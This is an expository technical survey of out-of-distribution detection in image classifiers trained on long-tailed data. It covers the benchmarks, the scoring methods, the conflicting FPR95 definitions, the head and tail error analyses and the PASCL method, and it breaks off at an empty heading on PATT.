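# Out-of-distribution detection with long-tailed training data: why it degrades, and how tail-class accuracy relates to false positives

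## The task, the data and the measures

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. Without it, an image classifier assigns every picture to one of its training classes, often with high confidence. The task is harder when the training data are long-tailed, meaning that class sizes fall steeply from a few large classes to many small ones. Classifiers trained on such data often misclassify images from the rare classes and also confuse them with inputs from no known class. Researchers disagree about why this happens. They also have not settled whether better accuracy on the rare classes must lead to more false positives, partly because papers define "false positive" differently.

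A system that sorts photographs of skin lesions might be trained on thousands of pictures of ordinary moles and perhaps twenty of Merkel-cell carcinoma, a rare cancer. The system should name Merkel-cell carcinoma when a patient has it. But if a patient has leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection absent from the training set, the system should flag the photograph for a dermatologist without naming a disease. The carcinoma photograph is in-distribution (ID) because it belongs to one of the training classes, however small, while the leishmaniasis photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD). The system has to tell them apart even though both look unusual compared with the moles.

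Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, posed the problem in this form. They distinguished it from a medical imaging study that treated all the common classes as ID and all the rare ones as OOD. In that setup, the rare cancer would have been a class to flag. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state the two requirements formally for a training set with $K$ classes of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_K$. The network must separate OOD images from ID images, and it must classify the ID images into the $K$ classes with an accuracy on the rare classes that is competitive with its accuracy on the common ones. It can therefore fail on a known lesion by misclassifying it or by flagging it as OOD, but on an unknown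 lesion only by assigning it to a known class.

### Long-tailed training sets

The usual summary of the skew is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest: $\rho = \max_i n_i / \min_i n_i$. Two of the three standard benchmarks start from a balanced collection of small photographs and discard training images until class sizes decay exponentially,

$$n_i = n_1\,\rho^{-(i-1)/(K-1)} .$$

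CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Its long-tailed version, CIFAR10-LT, normally has a ratio of 100, which makes each class about 60% as large as the one before it. The classes run in alphabetical order, and *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* lists their sizes:

| Class | Training images |
|---|---|
| airplane | 5,000 |
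| automobile | 2,997 |
| bird | 1,796 |
| cat | 1,077 |
| deer | 645 |
| dog | 387 |
| frog | 232 |
| horse | 139 |
| ship | 83 |
| truck | 50 |

The total is 12,406, about a quarter of the original set. Most papers call the more frequent half of the classes the head and the other half the tail. On that division the five head classes hold 11,515 images and the five tail classes 891, or 7%. (*Refined Separate Class Learning* draws the line elsewhere and by default counts 60% of the classes as tail.)

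CIFAR100-LT is constructed the same way but has 100 finer classes, which range from 500 images down to 5 and total 10,847. The 50 rarest classes have only 946 images combined, and 15 classes have fewer than ten each. ImageNet-LT is larger and less regular. It has 115,846 images in 1,000 classes, and its largest class has 1,280 images, 256 times as many as the smallest, which has 5.

The recipe for the two long-tailed CIFAR sets makes them much smaller than the balanced originals, as well as more skewed. In CIFAR10-LT, the truck class has a hundredth as many images as the airplane class, and a hundredth as many as it had in CIFAR-10. Scarce examples and unequal class frequencies could therefore explain a drop in performance between the two versions equally well, and separating these explanations takes further experiments.

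### Balanced test sets and sources of outliers

The ID test sets are balanced. CIFAR10-LT is tested on the original CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. The CIFAR100-LT test set also has 10,000 images, 100 per class. Trucks make up 0.4% of the CIFAR10-LT training data but 10% of the test data, so an error on a truck counts as much as an error on an airplane. This weighting suits applications where missing a rare class is serious, but it overstates the damage where rare classes are also rare in use. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues test on the ImageNet validation images, while *Refined Separate Class Learning* describes a balanced validation set of 20,000 images.

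The OOD test images for the two CIFAR benchmarks come from SC-OOD (short for "semantically coherent" OOD). *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this collection to fix a flaw in earlier tests, which treated one dataset as ID and every image in another as OOD, even when the two shared classes. For example, Tiny ImageNet, often used as the OOD dataset, contains golden retrievers and Persian cats, and CIFAR-10 has dog and cat classes. A detector could score well on such a test only by responding to low-level differences between the two image collections. Yang and colleagues checked the outlier datasets, first by class and then image by image, and relabelled as ID any image that belonged to a CIFAR class.

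Changing the labels had a large effect on published detectors. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly perturbs the input image. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, ODIN wrongly accepted 0.46% of the outliers under the old labels and 55.0% under the new ones.

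| Test set | Content | OOD images for CIFAR-10 | OOD images for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | surface textures | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| SVHN | street numbers | 26,032 | 26,032 |
| The other CIFAR set | objects | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | objects in 200 classes | 8,793 | 7,498 |
| LSUN | scenes | 9,998 | 7,571 |
| Places365 | scenes | 35,195 | 33,773 |

The relabelling removed only 2 of LSUN's 10,000 images from the outliers for CIFAR-10 but 2,429 for CIFAR-100, probably because CIFAR-100 has classes such as bed and couch that appear in pictures of rooms. Papers usually report the mean over the six sets, which gives the 5,640 texture images the same weight as the 35,195 images of places and combines easy outliers (house numbers) with hard ones (objects from the other CIFAR set).

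ImageNet-LT has one OOD test set, ImageNet-1k-OOD. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 classes at random from ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection of roughly 22,000 classes, and took 50 images from each. These classes do not overlap with the ID classes or the training outliers.

### Four scores

A detector reduces each image to one number, the OOD score, and flags the image when the number exceeds a threshold. The common scores use one of two layers of an ordinary classifier. The last layer outputs a number $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

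$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp f_c(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp f_j(x)} .$$

Just before that layer the network computes a vector $z(x)$, the features of the image.

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. The OOD score is the negative of the largest class probability,

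$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c\, p_c(x),$$

so an image with no clear winner among the classes scores high. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the probability as a degree of confidence. Random noise fed to their classifier of handwritten digits received an average top probability of 91%. Photographs of scenes fed to their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72%. Real CIFAR-10 images tended to score higher still, and that ordering is all a detector needs.

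Softmax discards information, however. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The energy score retains that overall level:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} \exp\!\big(f_c(x)/T\big),$$

where $T$ is a temperature, often 1. Two images with logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) have identical softmax outputs, but the energy of the second is lower by 10, which makes it look more like ID data. Yang and colleagues credit the energy score with theoretical consistency with the probability density of the data, something the MSP lacks.

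The other two scores work on the features. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes, and then measures how far the image lies from the nearest mean:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, \big(z(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(z(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The inverse covariance shrinks distances along directions in which the features vary a lot. Each $\mu_c$ is an estimate, computed from five images for the rarest classes of CIFAR100-LT.

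Nearest-neighbour distance dispenses with class means. It rescales all feature vectors to length one, finds the $k$-th closest training image and uses the distance to it:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{z(x)}{\lVert z(x)\rVert} - \frac{z(x_{(k)})}{\lVert z(x_{(k)})\rVert} \right\rVert .$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image. The score assumes no particular shape for a class in feature space, but computing it at test time requires the features of the training images.

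### Outlier exposure

All four scores can be read off a classifier whose training included no outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training instead. They assembled a large auxiliary set of images from outside the ID classes and added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{aux}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big].$$

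The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's output on an auxiliary outlier, and it is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. A well-trained model's top probability on outliers of the auxiliary kind should therefore be near 10% with ten classes and near 1% with a hundred, which lets the MSP score separate them from ID images. The method works in practice only if this behaviour carries over to kinds of outliers absent from training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it did, using $\lambda = 0.5$ for images. The share of ID images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for balanced CIFAR-10, with a threshold that caught 95% of the test outliers.

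Several later papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Udayangani and colleagues, write the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's output to the uniform distribution. Like the cross-entropy, this divergence is smallest when the output is uniform. It penalises extreme outputs more mildly, because it cannot exceed $\log K$, whereas the cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero.

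The long-tailed benchmarks reuse the earlier method and its data. For the CIFAR sets, the auxiliary outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues assembled ImageNet-Extra, which contains 517,711 images from 500 classes of ImageNet-22k. The test outliers for ImageNet-LT also come from ImageNet-22k, so they resemble the training outliers more than they would for a system in use.

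Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw a difficulty with imbalanced classes and noted that one could train the model's predictions on outliers to match the class priors (each class's share of the training data) instead of the uniform distribution. They did not pursue this because the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

### Logit adjustment

Class priors also enter through a standard remedy for poor accuracy on rare classes. A network trained on skewed data estimates the probability of class $c$ given image $x$ under the training frequencies. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,\pi_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the prior. Dividing by $\pi_c$ gives the answer that suits a balanced test set, and on the scale of logits division becomes subtraction:

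$$\tilde{p}_c(x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(f_c(x) - \tau \log \pi_c\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(f_j(x) - \tau \log \pi_j\big)} .$$

The constant $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction, and $\tau = 1$ corresponds to the full division. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this formula after training, with an additional output for outliers. The same idea can be applied during training by adding $\tau \log \pi_c$ to each logit inside the classification loss, so that the network must produce larger raw logits for rare classes to reach the same loss. In CIFAR10-LT, applying the correction after training with $\tau = 1$ raises the truck logit by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to the airplane logit. If an image is labelled airplane and its truck logit is 4 lower than its airplane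 logit, the correction changes the label to truck.

Logit adjustment can undo the flat output that outlier exposure trains a model to give on outliers. Suppose that outlier exposure has worked perfectly and the ten logits for some outlier are all equal. Logit adjustment with the CIFAR10-LT priors and $\tau = 1$ then gives truck a probability of about 40% and airplane 0.4%. If the training target for outliers had been the class priors, the adjusted output would be flat. The remark by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore matters, though it affects detection only where the OOD score comes from the adjusted outputs.

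### AUROC and the two measures named FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big).$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation, and it requires no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the score does not change it, so either group can be called positive. Another common measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which group is called positive and on the proportion of positives in the test data, so some papers report two versions, one with each group as the positive.

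A deployed detector needs a threshold, and papers differ in how they set it. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives.

| | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive inputs | OOD | ID |
| The threshold | flags 95% of OOD inputs | accepts 95% of ID inputs |
| The measure | share of ID inputs flagged as OOD | share of OOD inputs accepted as ID |
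| Called FPR95 by | Hendrycks and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Liang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Miao and colleagues |

In the skin clinic example, the false rejection rate is the share of patients with known conditions whom the system refers needlessly when it is set to catch 95% of the unknown conditions. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown conditions that the system labels as known ones when it is set to refer 5% of the known conditions needlessly. Lower is better for both. The two rates describe opposite ends of the same curve, so when the curves of two detectors cross, one detector can have the lower false rejection rate and the other the lower false acceptance rate.

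Papers use the name FPR95 for two different measures, so their figures are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% for the MSP baseline on CIFAR-10, which is the share of ID images flagged as OOD. Liang and colleagues report 34.7% for the same baseline against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, which is the share of OOD images accepted as ID. Wang and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues as a model for their measures but define FPR95 the other way round. Miao and colleagues state that their FPR differs from that of Wang and colleagues, so *Refined Separate Class Learning* reports a rerun of their method under the other definition. Some published tables still mix the two definitions.

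With long-tailed data, it also matters which ID images the detector flags. The false acceptance rate is measured with 5% of the ID test images flagged, whichever classes they come from. For CIFAR10-LT, that is 500 of 10,000 images, so the detector could reject half of all trucks and no other ID images without changing the rate. The false rejection rate includes every flagged truck, but because it is an average over all classes, it doesn't show which classes the rejected images come from either.

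Tail accuracy measures classification separately from detection. It is the share of tail-class test images that receive the right class label, whether or not the detector would flag them. Accuracy on only the images that pass the detector can improve as detection gets worse. Wang and colleagues report such a figure alongside ordinary accuracy. For a model trained on CIFAR10-LT with outlier exposure, the threshold that caught 95% of the SVHN house numbers flagged 16% of the ID images, and accuracy on the rest was 81%. The threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-100 outliers, which are harder to detect, flagged 57% of the ID images, and accuracy on the rest was 95%. The classifier labelled 74% of all ID images correctly in both cases. Accuracy was higher in the second case because the detector removed more of the images that the classifier would have got wrong.

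## How far detection falls on long-tailed data, and which classes bear the errors

Detection gets much worse when the training data are long-tailed. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained six detectors twice, once on the full CIFAR-10 training set and once on CIFAR10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. They used ResNet18 throughout and tested every model on the balanced CIFAR-10 test images and the six SC-OOD outlier sets. For outlier exposure, accuracy fell from 92.81% to 73.30%, and the average false rejection rate rose from 14.59% to 34.80%. This rate is the share of known test images flagged as outliers at the threshold that catches 95% of the real outliers.

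Of the other five detectors, the MSP baseline is an ordinary classifier that sees no outliers in training, and the remaining four train on auxiliary outliers with different losses. EnergyOE raises the energy score of outliers. OECC changes the penalty that outlier exposure puts on non-uniform outputs and adds a term to calibrate the model's confidence. NTOM puts outliers in one extra class and selects the most informative outliers for each round of training, while SOFL spreads them over several extra classes.

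| Detector | AUROC, balanced → long-tailed | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.86 → 72.28 | 52.52 → 66.07 | 93.45 → 72.34 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.68 → 89.92 | 14.59 → 34.80 | 92.81 → 73.30 |
| EnergyOE | 96.59 → 89.31 | 14.80 → 40.88 | 93.07 → 74.68 |
| SOFL | 96.74 → 91.13 | 14.57 → 34.98 | 89.13 → 54.42 |
| OECC | 96.27 → 87.28 | 14.77 → 45.24 | 91.95 → 60.16 |
| NTOM | 96.92 → 92.89 | 14.95 → 29.03 | 91.44 → 66.41 |

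Across the five detectors other than outlier exposure, the false rejection rate rises by 13.6 points (MSP) to 30.5 points (OECC), and accuracy falls by 18.4 points (EnergyOE) to 34.7 points (SOFL). MSP's small rise does not show that it is robust, because it already flagged more than half of the known images after balanced training, and its AUROC falls more than any other detector's.

The five detectors trained with outliers have nearly the same false rejection rate on balanced data, between 14.57% and 14.95%, but range from 29% to 45% on long-tailed data. Comparing them only on balanced data would not have shown which loss works better on long-tailed data.

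The table uses one model per detector and training set, but Wang and colleagues also trained outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT six times. The false rejection rate averaged 34.65% with a standard deviation of 0.46 points, so chance variation between runs cannot explain a 20-point rise. Adding any of three standard corrections for long-tailed data to outlier exposure did not help much, leaving the rate between 33.8% and 37.1%.

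### Imbalance and the smaller training set

CIFAR10-LT is a quarter the size of CIFAR-10, so these figures measure the combined effect of imbalance and having less data. Training on a balanced set of about 12,400 images, or 1,240 per class, would help separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

Results at other imbalance ratios give some indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues repeated the outlier exposure experiment at a ratio of 50. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports results for EnergyOE at ratios of 10, 50 and 100, but uses the false acceptance rate as its measure. The approximate size of each training set can be calculated from the formula for class sizes.

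| Imbalance ratio | Training images | Images in rarest class | Outlier exposure: false rejection rate | Outlier exposure: accuracy | EnergyOE: false acceptance rate | EnergyOE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 14.59 | 92.81 | – | – |
| 10 | about 20,400 | 500 | – | – | 25.26 | 88.47 |
| 50 | about 14,000 | 100 | 24.73 | 83.34 | 29.74 | 81.23 |
| 100 | 12,406 | 50 | 34.80 | 73.30 | 33.80 | 74.57 |

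The total number of training images is a poor predictor of how much detection degrades. For outlier exposure, going from balanced data to an imbalance ratio of 50 removes about 36,000 images and adds 10 points to the false rejection rate. Going from 50 to 100 removes only about 1,600 more and adds another 10 points. For EnergyOE, going from a ratio of 10 to 50 removes about 6,400 images and raises the false acceptance rate by 4.5 points, and going from 50 to 100 raises it by another 4.1 points.

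Raising the imbalance ratio from 50 to 100 removes a much larger share of images from the tail than from the head. The five rarest classes shrink from about 1,430 images to 891, and the truck class from 100 to 50. These classes then have fewer images both in absolute terms and relative to the head. The ratio experiments make the overall size of the training set unlikely to be the main cause, but they don't show which of the other two changes matters.

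How far detection falls also depends on the training procedure. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) compares methods on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR. Performance dropped sharply on the imbalanced data for VOS and NPOS, which synthesise their outliers, and for DivMix, which trains a network from scratch and reached an accuracy of only 58.64%. Methods that fine-tune an already trained classifier degraded much less.

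Newer methods have not eliminated the problem. Miao, Zheng and colleagues proposed AdaptOD, which uses the images it flags during testing to update its estimate of the outlier distribution. They report an AUROC of 94.69% on CIFAR10-LT, still below the 96% to 97% that Wang and colleagues obtained with older methods on balanced data. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) evaluated models from seven training methods with six OOD scores each. The best combination reached an AUROC of 90.17% on CIFAR10-LT, but they used different test outliers, so this figure is only roughly comparable.

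### Head and tail classes tested separately

In their work on calibrated outlier class learning, Miao and colleagues tested detection separately for head-class and tail-class images, comparing each group with the outliers. With outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC was 95.97% for the head and 82.60% for the tail. The head figure is close to the 96.68% that Wang and colleagues measured over all classes after balanced training, so most of the decline comes from the tail.

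Miao, Zheng and colleagues later ran the same test on EnergyOE and AdaptOD. The table combines both sets of results. "Outlier class" is a classifier with one extra output for outliers, and COCL adds the calibration and extra training losses that Miao and colleagues proposed.

| Training data | Detector | AUROC, head | AUROC, tail | False acceptance rate, head | False acceptance rate, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
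| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier exposure | 95.97 | 82.60 | 20.57 | 72.10 |
| CIFAR10-LT | EnergyOE | 95.88 | 83.45 | 23.06 | 58.61 |
| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier class | 95.79 | 84.84 | 22.67 | 52.73 |
| CIFAR10-LT | COCL | 96.34 | 91.91 | 19.59 | 34.30 |
| CIFAR10-LT | AdaptOD | 98.20 | 93.40 | 11.20 | 30.70 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Outlier exposure | 84.42 | 64.08 | 70.17 | 92.48 |
| CIFAR100-LT | EnergyOE | 84.22 | 67.63 | 69.42 | 81.77 |
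| CIFAR100-LT | Outlier class | 83.85 | 66.11 | 67.94 | 82.53 |
| CIFAR100-LT | COCL | 87.73 | 74.85 | 66.01 | 77.01 |
| CIFAR100-LT | AdaptOD | 91.81 | 78.34 | 58.49 | 70.82 |

With outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, a threshold that accepts 95% of head images also accepts 21% of outliers, while one that accepts 95% of tail images accepts 72%. On CIFAR100-LT, accepting 95% of tail images lets in 92% of outliers, close to the 95% that random scoring would let in. No threshold on this score accepts nearly all tail images and still rejects a useful share of the outliers.

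On CIFAR10-LT, COCL improves on outlier exposure almost entirely in the tail, where its AUROC is 9.3 points higher, compared with 0.4 points higher in the head. Every detector in the table still separates head classes from out-of-distribution data better than it separates tail classes, and on CIFAR100-LT the gap between head and tail remains about 13 points for COCL and AdaptOD.

The separate head and tail results should be treated with some caution. If head and tail classes each make up half of the test images, their AUROCs should average to the AUROC for the whole test set. For outlier exposure on CIFAR10-LT, the average is 89.3%, close to the reported 89.8%. For EnergyOE, the average is 89.7% but the reported figure is 91.9%, so the separate and overall results probably come from different runs. This 2.2-point discrepancy is still much smaller than the 12-point gap between head and tail.

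The tail classes might also be harder to tell from outliers regardless of their size. Neither paper gives the same split for a model trained on balanced data, which would test this. But the gap is larger on CIFAR100-LT, where the classes are in alphabetical order and each half contains 50 varied classes. Most of the difficult classes are unlikely to fall in the second half of the alphabet by chance.

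Classification errors also fall mostly on tail classes. Miao and colleagues report that a model trained with outlier exposure correctly classifies 73.59% of all CIFAR10-LT test images but only 55.91% of those from tail classes. If the test images are split evenly between head and tail, this implies about 91% accuracy on the head, nearly that of a model trained on the full balanced set. Tail accuracy on CIFAR100-LT is 12.59%. On ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure gave 54.29% accuracy on head classes and 20.90% on tail classes.

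### The classes of the wrongly flagged and wrongly accepted images

The separate tests show that detectors confuse tail images with outliers, but not which classes detectors assign to the outliers they accept. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted both kinds of error by class for three detectors trained on CIFAR10-LT: outlier exposure, an energy-based detector and PASCL, the method by Wang and colleagues that pushes tail-image features away from outlier features.

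Liu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it caught 95% of the outliers. They then grouped the known images wrongly flagged as outliers according to their true class. The missed 5% of outliers belong to none of the ten classes, so they grouped those by the class the classifier assigned. With all three detectors, the flagged known images came mostly from tail classes, and the missed outliers mostly received head-class labels.

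Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work dealt with only half of the problem because it concentrated on the confusion between tail images and outliers. Their count supports this, but it covers only the outliers that look most like known images. Among the outliers that the detectors caught, the predicted classes were spread almost evenly. Under outlier exposure, the average probability of the predicted class was between 0.11 and 0.16 for each of the ten classes, close to the 0.10 of a uniform output, so the predicted label was nearly arbitrary. The preference for head classes therefore appears in the outliers whose probabilities outlier exposure failed to flatten.

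Liu and colleagues also describe the number of correctly accepted known images as insensitive to class size. That can be only loosely true, because each class has 1,000 test images, so a class with more images wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution has fewer correctly accepted.

Miao and colleagues found a broader preference for head classes in the detector with an extra outlier class. Across all test outliers, caught or not, its average confidence in head classes was higher than in tail classes. Among known images, those from tail classes had higher average OOD scores than those from head classes. Both patterns thus appear in this detector as well as in detectors that aim for a uniform output.

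Some outliers may resemble head classes for reasons unrelated to class size. For example, any classifier might mistake a landscape with a lot of sky for an airplane photograph. Repeating the count with a model trained on balanced data would show how much of the bias toward head classes comes from such resemblances, but Liu and colleagues did not do this. The evidence that tail images get flagged as outliers is stronger, because it comes from the separation tests as well as the counts.

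Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors. A more lenient threshold accepts more trucks and ships but also more outliers, and a stricter one rejects more of both. An explanation of why detection degrades on long-tailed data has to account for why detectors flag images from rare known classes as unknown and why they assign most of the unknown images they accept to common classes.

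## The view that rare classes look like outliers because the model has seen too few of them

One explanation for these errors is that the model was trained on too few images of the rare classes to classify new ones confidently. Wang and colleagues made this argument for classifiers trained with outlier exposure. A network trained on only fifty truck photographs makes low-confidence predictions on new truck images, and outlier exposure trains it to make near-uniform predictions on outliers. An OOD score that rises as confidence falls is therefore high for both. The final layer computes its logits from the features, so trucks and outliers can also end up with similar features.

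Wang and colleagues call this an intuitive explanation but did not test it. One test would be to vary the number of tail images while holding each class's share of the data fixed.

### Feature plots of tail images and outliers

As evidence, they trained ResNet18 with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR10-LT, then plotted the features of 100 test images per class and 100 outliers in two dimensions. After balanced training, the outliers were separate from all ten classes. After long-tailed training, the outliers overlapped heavily with tail classes such as horse and ship, but remained separate from airplanes, automobiles and birds.

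A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in the 512 features that ResNet18 computes per image, so images far apart in feature space can land on the same spot. Each plot also covers only one trained model and 100 of the roughly 95,000 test outliers. The separate AUROCs that Miao and colleagues measured for head and tail classes are better evidence that the overlap is real. Neither the plots nor the AUROCs identify the cause, because ships are both few in number and a small share of the training data.

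Researchers also disagree about what tail-class features look like. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, describe them as sparse and poorly clustered. He, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted 400 test images per class for a model trained with outlier exposure and found that ships, a tail class, occupied a much smaller area than automobiles, a head class. They argue that in contrastive training, which pushes different classes apart, the many head images squeeze the tail classes together. The area a class covers in a plot depends on the projection, so a plot can't settle the disagreement either.

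### PASCL: pushing tail images away from outliers

If tail images and outliers overlap, one remedy is to train the network to separate them. PASCL, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, does this with a modified supervised contrastive loss. For an image $x$, called the anchor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{c}(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)} \log\frac{\exp\big(h(x)^{\top}h(p)/t\big)}{\sum_{a\in A(x)}\exp\big(h(x)^{\top}h(a)/t\big)} .$$

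The vector $h(x)$ comes from a small extra network applied to the features. $P(x)$ contains the positives, which are other images with the anchor's label, and $A(x)$ contains every image that the loss compares with the anchor. The rest of $A(x)$ are negatives. The loss falls when the anchor becomes more similar to its positives and less similar to its negatives. The temperature $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1, so an image whose similarity to the anchor is 0.2 higher counts about seven times as much in the sum.

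The original version of this loss uses every image as an anchor and compares it with every other image. If the training data include outliers, they form one more class. PASCL changes this in two ways.

*Partiality* means that the loss leaves out head images. Head images outnumber tail images by about 13 to 1 in CIFAR10-LT, so a loss that pushed outliers away from all known images would mostly teach the network to separate outliers from head classes, which it already does well. *Asymmetry* means that outliers serve as negatives but never as anchors. The loss pulls the features of a truck image towards those of other trucks and away from those of outliers, but it does not pull the features of outliers towards one another. Wang and colleagues reason that the auxiliary images show many unrelated things, so their features should not be made similar.

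When the anchor is a truck, the positives are other trucks and the negatives are dogs, frogs, horses, ships and outliers. Positives are also scarce, because a random batch of 256 CIFAR10-LT images contains one truck on average. A truck therefore often has no other truck to move towards unless the training procedure adds altered copies of it.

Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on CIFAR10-LT, with SVHN house numbers as the outliers. The table gives means and standard deviations over six runs.

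| Loss added to outlier exposure | Anchors | Images compared with the anchor | AUROC | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95.10 ± 1.01 | 16.15 ± 1.52 |
| Original contrastive loss | all ID, outliers | all ID, outliers | 95.34 ± 1.58 | 15.12 ± 3.07 |
| Partial only | tail, outliers | tail, outliers | 95.01 ± 1.25 | 15.31 ± 4.35 |
| Asymmetric only | all ID | all ID, outliers | 94.91 ± 1.43 | 15.57 ± 1.19 |
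| Both (PASCL) | tail | tail, outliers | 96.63 ± 0.90 | 12.18 ± 3.33 |

Neither change helps on its own, but together they lower the false rejection rate by about 4 points. The advantage over the original contrastive loss is less certain, because the 2.9-point difference is smaller than either method's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues also chose SVHN for this test because PASCL gains more there than on most other outlier sets.

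A second experiment varied the share of classes that count as tail and averaged the results over all six outlier sets. On CIFAR10-LT, AUROC was 89.45% without the contrastive loss, 89.73% with every class as an anchor and 91.10% with only the rarest half. The false rejection rates were 35.21%, 33.05% and 32.63%. Leaving out the head classes therefore accounts for most of the gain in AUROC but little of the drop in false rejection rate.

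### The second branch for classification

PASCL also includes a remedy for misclassification. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using means and variances estimated from the training batches. With outlier exposure, those batches mix known images and outliers, so the estimates do not fit the known images alone. Wang and colleagues argue that the mixed estimates suit detection but harm classification.

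Their solution, auxiliary branch finetuning, gives the network a second copy of every batch normalisation layer and of the final classification layer. They first train the main network with the ordinary classification loss, the outlier exposure loss at weight 0.5 and the contrastive loss at weight 0.1. Then they freeze everything except the copies and train those for three epochs (passes through the data) on known images only, with logit adjustment in the loss. Each test image goes through the network twice, once with the original layers to get the OOD score and once with the copies to get the class label, so the fine-tuning cannot affect detection. The copies enlarge a ResNet50 from 94.1 to 94.4 megabytes.

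### Gains from PASCL

| Training data | Method | AUROC | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier exposure | 89.77 ± 0.27 | 34.65 ± 0.46 | 73.84 ± 0.77 |
| CIFAR10-LT | PASCL | 90.99 ± 0.19 | 33.36 ± 0.79 | 77.08 ± 1.01 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Outlier exposure | 72.91 ± 0.68 | 68.89 ± 1.07 | 39.04 ± 0.37 |
| CIFAR100-LT | PASCL | 73.32 ± 0.32 | 67.44 ± 0.58 | 43.10 ± 0.47 |
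| ImageNet-LT | Outlier exposure | 66.33 | 88.22 | 37.60 |
| ImageNet-LT | PASCL | 68.00 | 87.53 | 45.49 |

PASCL lowers the false rejection rate on CIFAR10-LT by 1.29 points. With six runs per method, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it reverses only about a sixteenth of the 20 or so points that long-tailed training had added. The rate falls by 4 points when the outliers are house numbers and by 1.8 when they are textures, but it rises slightly, from 56.96% to 57.27%, when they are object photographs from CIFAR-100. If the overlap between tail images and outliers is the main problem, then PASCL either removes little of it or removes it mainly for outliers that were already easy to detect.

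Accuracy improves more, with tail accuracy on ImageNet-LT rising by 15.4 points to 36.26% while head accuracy barely changes. Fine-tuning the second branch accounts for 4.2 of the 7.9 points gained in overall accuracy. That step uses logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequencies without adding tail images, so the improvement does not clearly support the scarcity argument.

### PATT: generating more variety for rare classes

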